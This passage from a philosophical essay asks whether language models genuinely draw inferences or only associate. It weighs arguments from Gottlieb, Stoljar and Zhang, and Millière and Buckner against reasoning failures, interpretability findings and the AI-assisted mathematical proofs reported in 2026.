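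- Paul Boghossian holds that people infer something only if they take their premises to support it. They can be wrong about that, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing the stick.
- Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that an inference follows a formal rule built into the mind, whatever the subject. Nothing requires the rule to be a good one. A mind could have a rule that goes from "If it rained, the street is wet" and "The street is wet" to "It rained".
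- Cameron Buckner holds that the simplest inferences sort a situation by its similarity to earlier ones. Some lions have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe whose legs are stuck in a sandy riverbed. If the sand is slightly too shallow, a lioness may misjudge the situation and get kicked in the head, but she has still made an inference.

These examples all concern thinkers that sometimes get things right. The reply is less convincing for the case Stoljar and Zhang imagined, in which something never does. A child who writes 14 for 7 + 6 has added badly, but a child who writes a random number after every plus sign isn't adding at all. Similarly, Stoljar and Zhang can accept that every bad inference is an inference and still deny that a system that never infers well is inferring at all.

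That defence has a weakness, because their definition requires *most* inferences to be correct. A system whose inferences are correct 40 per cent of the time is not rational in this sense, even though it is very different from the child who writes random numbers.

### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that models, if they think, are arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. Rocks are arational too, but models would differ from rocks in having thoughts and moving between them purely by association. The claim is conditional because they assume, without arguing for it, that models have mental states that represent the world. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether norms of rationality apply to models at all, concentrating on norms of coherence, such as not accepting both a statement and its denial.

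An association is a direct link through which one mental state sets off another, with no rule in between. The link itself has no meaning, so a man whose mind jumps from "unscrupulous" to "lawyer" hasn't judged that lawyers are unscrupulous. He would still say that the word made him think of lawyers, so Gottlieb and colleagues see no reason to deny that associating is thinking. On that view, a purely associative model would at least be a thinker in Rapaport's minimal sense.

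The claim that a model only associates is about the steps between thoughts, not the material that carries them out. It therefore doesn't follow from the fact that a neural network consists of weighted links. Gottlieb and colleagues need a test that doesn't depend on what the network is made of, so they ask which interventions can change a step.

Mandelbaum gives the example of someone who eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and then vomits. The smell of lutefisk will make that person feel sick, even after they learn that the lutefisk was poisoned and that they have no reason to blame the dish itself. The nausea may fade if they keep smelling lutefisk without being sick (extinction), or change if they come to link the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). People revise an inference, by contrast, when they learn of a reason to doubt it. A woman who concludes from a wet street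 that it has rained will think again if she hears that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by.

A step is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning, and not reasons, can directly change it. Gottlieb and colleagues apply this test to four ways of changing what a model does.

| Way of changing the model | Example | How they classify it |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" trains on Wikipedia, and begins to follow "sleep" with "peacefully" | Extinction |
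| Training on people's ratings | Low scores stop a model from telling users "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Raising the temperature | A model that always said "France" gives more varied answers | An indirect change, like putting an electrode in a brain |
| Chatting | A user tells the model that Baltimore isn't in Texas | Not an appeal to reasons, even if it looks like one |

### Talking a model out of an answer

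Chatting is the hardest case for Gottlieb and colleagues, and they spend the most time on it. Suppose a user writes that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4. Models answer 9, apparently having found the rule *y* = 2*x* + 1 in the prompt. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning, but not much like associative learning.

They answer that to act for a reason, a thinker has to believe it. Beliefs are lasting states, so a model's beliefs would have to be stored in its parameters. Those parameters stay fixed during a chat, so nothing a user types can become one of the model's beliefs or reasons.

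They also consider a less demanding idea, that a message appeals to reason by redirecting the model's attention. They borrow a reply from the philosopher Susanna Siegel, who holds that attention can be rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. For example, a recruiter might look only at certain parts of a CV because of a conclusion she has drawn from a prejudice. So attention could count as evidence of inference only if someone had first shown that the model was already making inferences.

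The argument about beliefs seems too strong. If a passenger hears that her train now leaves from platform 6, the announcement is her reason for walking there, even if she forgets the number by evening. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, and a model's internal activity changes with every message even though its parameters don't. They would have to explain why none of that activity could be a momentary judgement.

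There is also a gap in the argument's second premise, that only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a model's steps. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that chatting seems to be neither. If chatting directly changes those steps at all, the premise is false, whether or not the change counts as rational, so they have to deny that chatting changes them directly. But the test in the lutefisk example was whether new information changed the response. A model told about the street-cleaning lorry will usually change its answer about the rain straight away, which makes it more like the woman in the street than the person who feels sick.

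They could reply that the lorry is just another cue that triggers a different association, as "river" changes what "bank" brings to mind. Ordinary conversations can't rule this out, because familiar associations and good reasoning usually lead to the same answer. Cases where they lead to different answers are more informative.

### When familiar wording misleads

Millière and Buckner explain the difference using a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Some steps depend on their particular content, as when "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat". Others work the same way whatever their content, as when "if P then Q" and "P" lead to "Q", whether P concerns cats or interest rates. A system that relies on the first kind should make mistakes when someone alters a familiar problem without making it harder.

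Models have often failed when familiar questions were altered. In 2023, Zečević and colleagues reported that models could fail on variations of well-known trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier. Other researchers found similar failures with altered versions of many easy tasks. Most of these results are from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

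There are more recent failures, though the evidence is thinner. *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (2026) describes a single conversation in July 2026 with a paid version of ChatGPT about a disjunctive syllogism, an argument of the form "P or Q; not P; therefore Q". ChatGPT failed to recognise two statements as contradictory although the user had stipulated that they were. It also confused whether the premises were true with whether anyone had shown them to be true. When asked repeatedly whether the argument was sound, it changed its answer from a qualified yes to no and then back to yes, without receiving any relevant new information. It is hard to see what reason the model could have had for these changes.

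People also let content interfere with logic. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and say which ones they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but many people choose E and 4. They do much better if the rule is about drinking age and the cards show what people are drinking and how old they are. According to Millière and Buckner, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in language models, which also tended to be less confident on the problems that took people longer.

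Research on the internal workings of neural networks suggests that inference and association can occur together. Y. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on short programs in which one variable takes its value from another, which takes its value from a third. The network first relied on shallow shortcuts, then developed a general method for following the chain that worked for any variables and values. That network learned from programs rather than ordinary text, but G. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied language models and found a circuit for syllogisms that didn't depend on the subject matter. The model's knowledge of the world could override this circuit, so a model might have trouble with "All mammals can fly; whales are mammals; therefore whales can fly", which is valid but has a false conclusion.

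This counts against the claim that models have *purely* associative minds. It also makes isolated errors weaker evidence for that claim, because a system that can follow a rule may still fail to do so when a strong association interferes.

### The mathematics of 2026

A long proof is a severe test of the associative view. Suppose a system has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step of a 1,000-step proof right, independently of the other steps. The chance that it gets the whole proof right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

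On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to the manuscripts, the model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and resolved the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

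Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Some of the others contained mistakes. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen more. The sign error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two of the manuscripts had taken from the third. By Gottlieb and colleagues' reasoning, a wrong sign in the middle of a proof looks more like a bad inference than like no inference.

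More results followed in November. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that David Turturian used Claude Fable 5.2 to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, who helped formulate the conjecture, thinks the proof is correct but says he doesn't fully understand it.

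Nobody had written these proofs before, so a model couldn't have produced them by recalling a question paired with its answer. But associations could still have suggested the steps. A system that can discard failed steps can keep guessing until one works, so it doesn't need to get 99 per cent of them right the first time. Human mathematicians also have hunches and check them. On this account, the guessing may be associative, but the checking has to depend on whether one line follows from another, which is very close to what people mean by inference. A defender of the associative view could still reply that something outside the model, such as the proof checker Lean, does the checking.

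The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Infobae, says OpenAI should also publish the problems its model couldn't solve. Those failures would help settle how the model works. A model that gave up when it couldn't justify a step would look more like a reasoner than one that wrote something plausible every time.

The proofs also give a reason to doubt Stoljar and Zhang's second premise. Each line of a Lean proof follows from what comes before it, so if the model has beliefs corresponding to those lines, its inferences are correct. Stoljar and Zhang could object that these beliefs are only about formulas, but that objection is weaker in mathematics than in geography, since a mathematician can also check a step by looking only at the formulas. However, success in mathematics doesn't show that a model can infer a fire from smoke.

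### Who or what makes the inference

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a model's abilities do not show that it draws inferences, because a model could have an ability that involves inference without itself inferring anything. They compare this to seeing. Many different scenes could produce the same image on the retina, so the visual system has to settle on one, which involves something like inference. When a woman sees a cup, a part of her does this, but nobody thinks that she herself has inferred that the cup is there.

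The comparison with vision works better for some abilities than for others. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after someone has measured them. Knowing their lengths doesn't change the process that produces the illusion. Someone doing accounts, by contrast, can say how they got a figure, use it elsewhere and correct it if a receipt turns out to be wrong. A model's proof seems closer to the accounts, because its intermediate results are in the text, where the model can reuse or revise them. However, a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer, so a clear proof isn't a reliable record of how the model found it.

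It is also easier to separate the part from the whole in a person. Everyone agrees that the woman is a thinker, and her visual system is part of her. With a model, the larger thinker might be the network, a single conversation or the whole product. No single pass through the network derives a long theorem from the axioms. If anything does, it is the running conversation, including the text written so far. Anyone who claims that only a part of the system infers has to identify the whole or accept that inferences can occur without a thinker.

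Some critics will accept that. Lean follows logical rules more strictly than any mathematician, and few people would say it thinks. But Lean only checks whether a step is allowed, and at any point in a proof, countless allowed steps lead nowhere. Finding useful steps is a different ability, which any person or program would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis.
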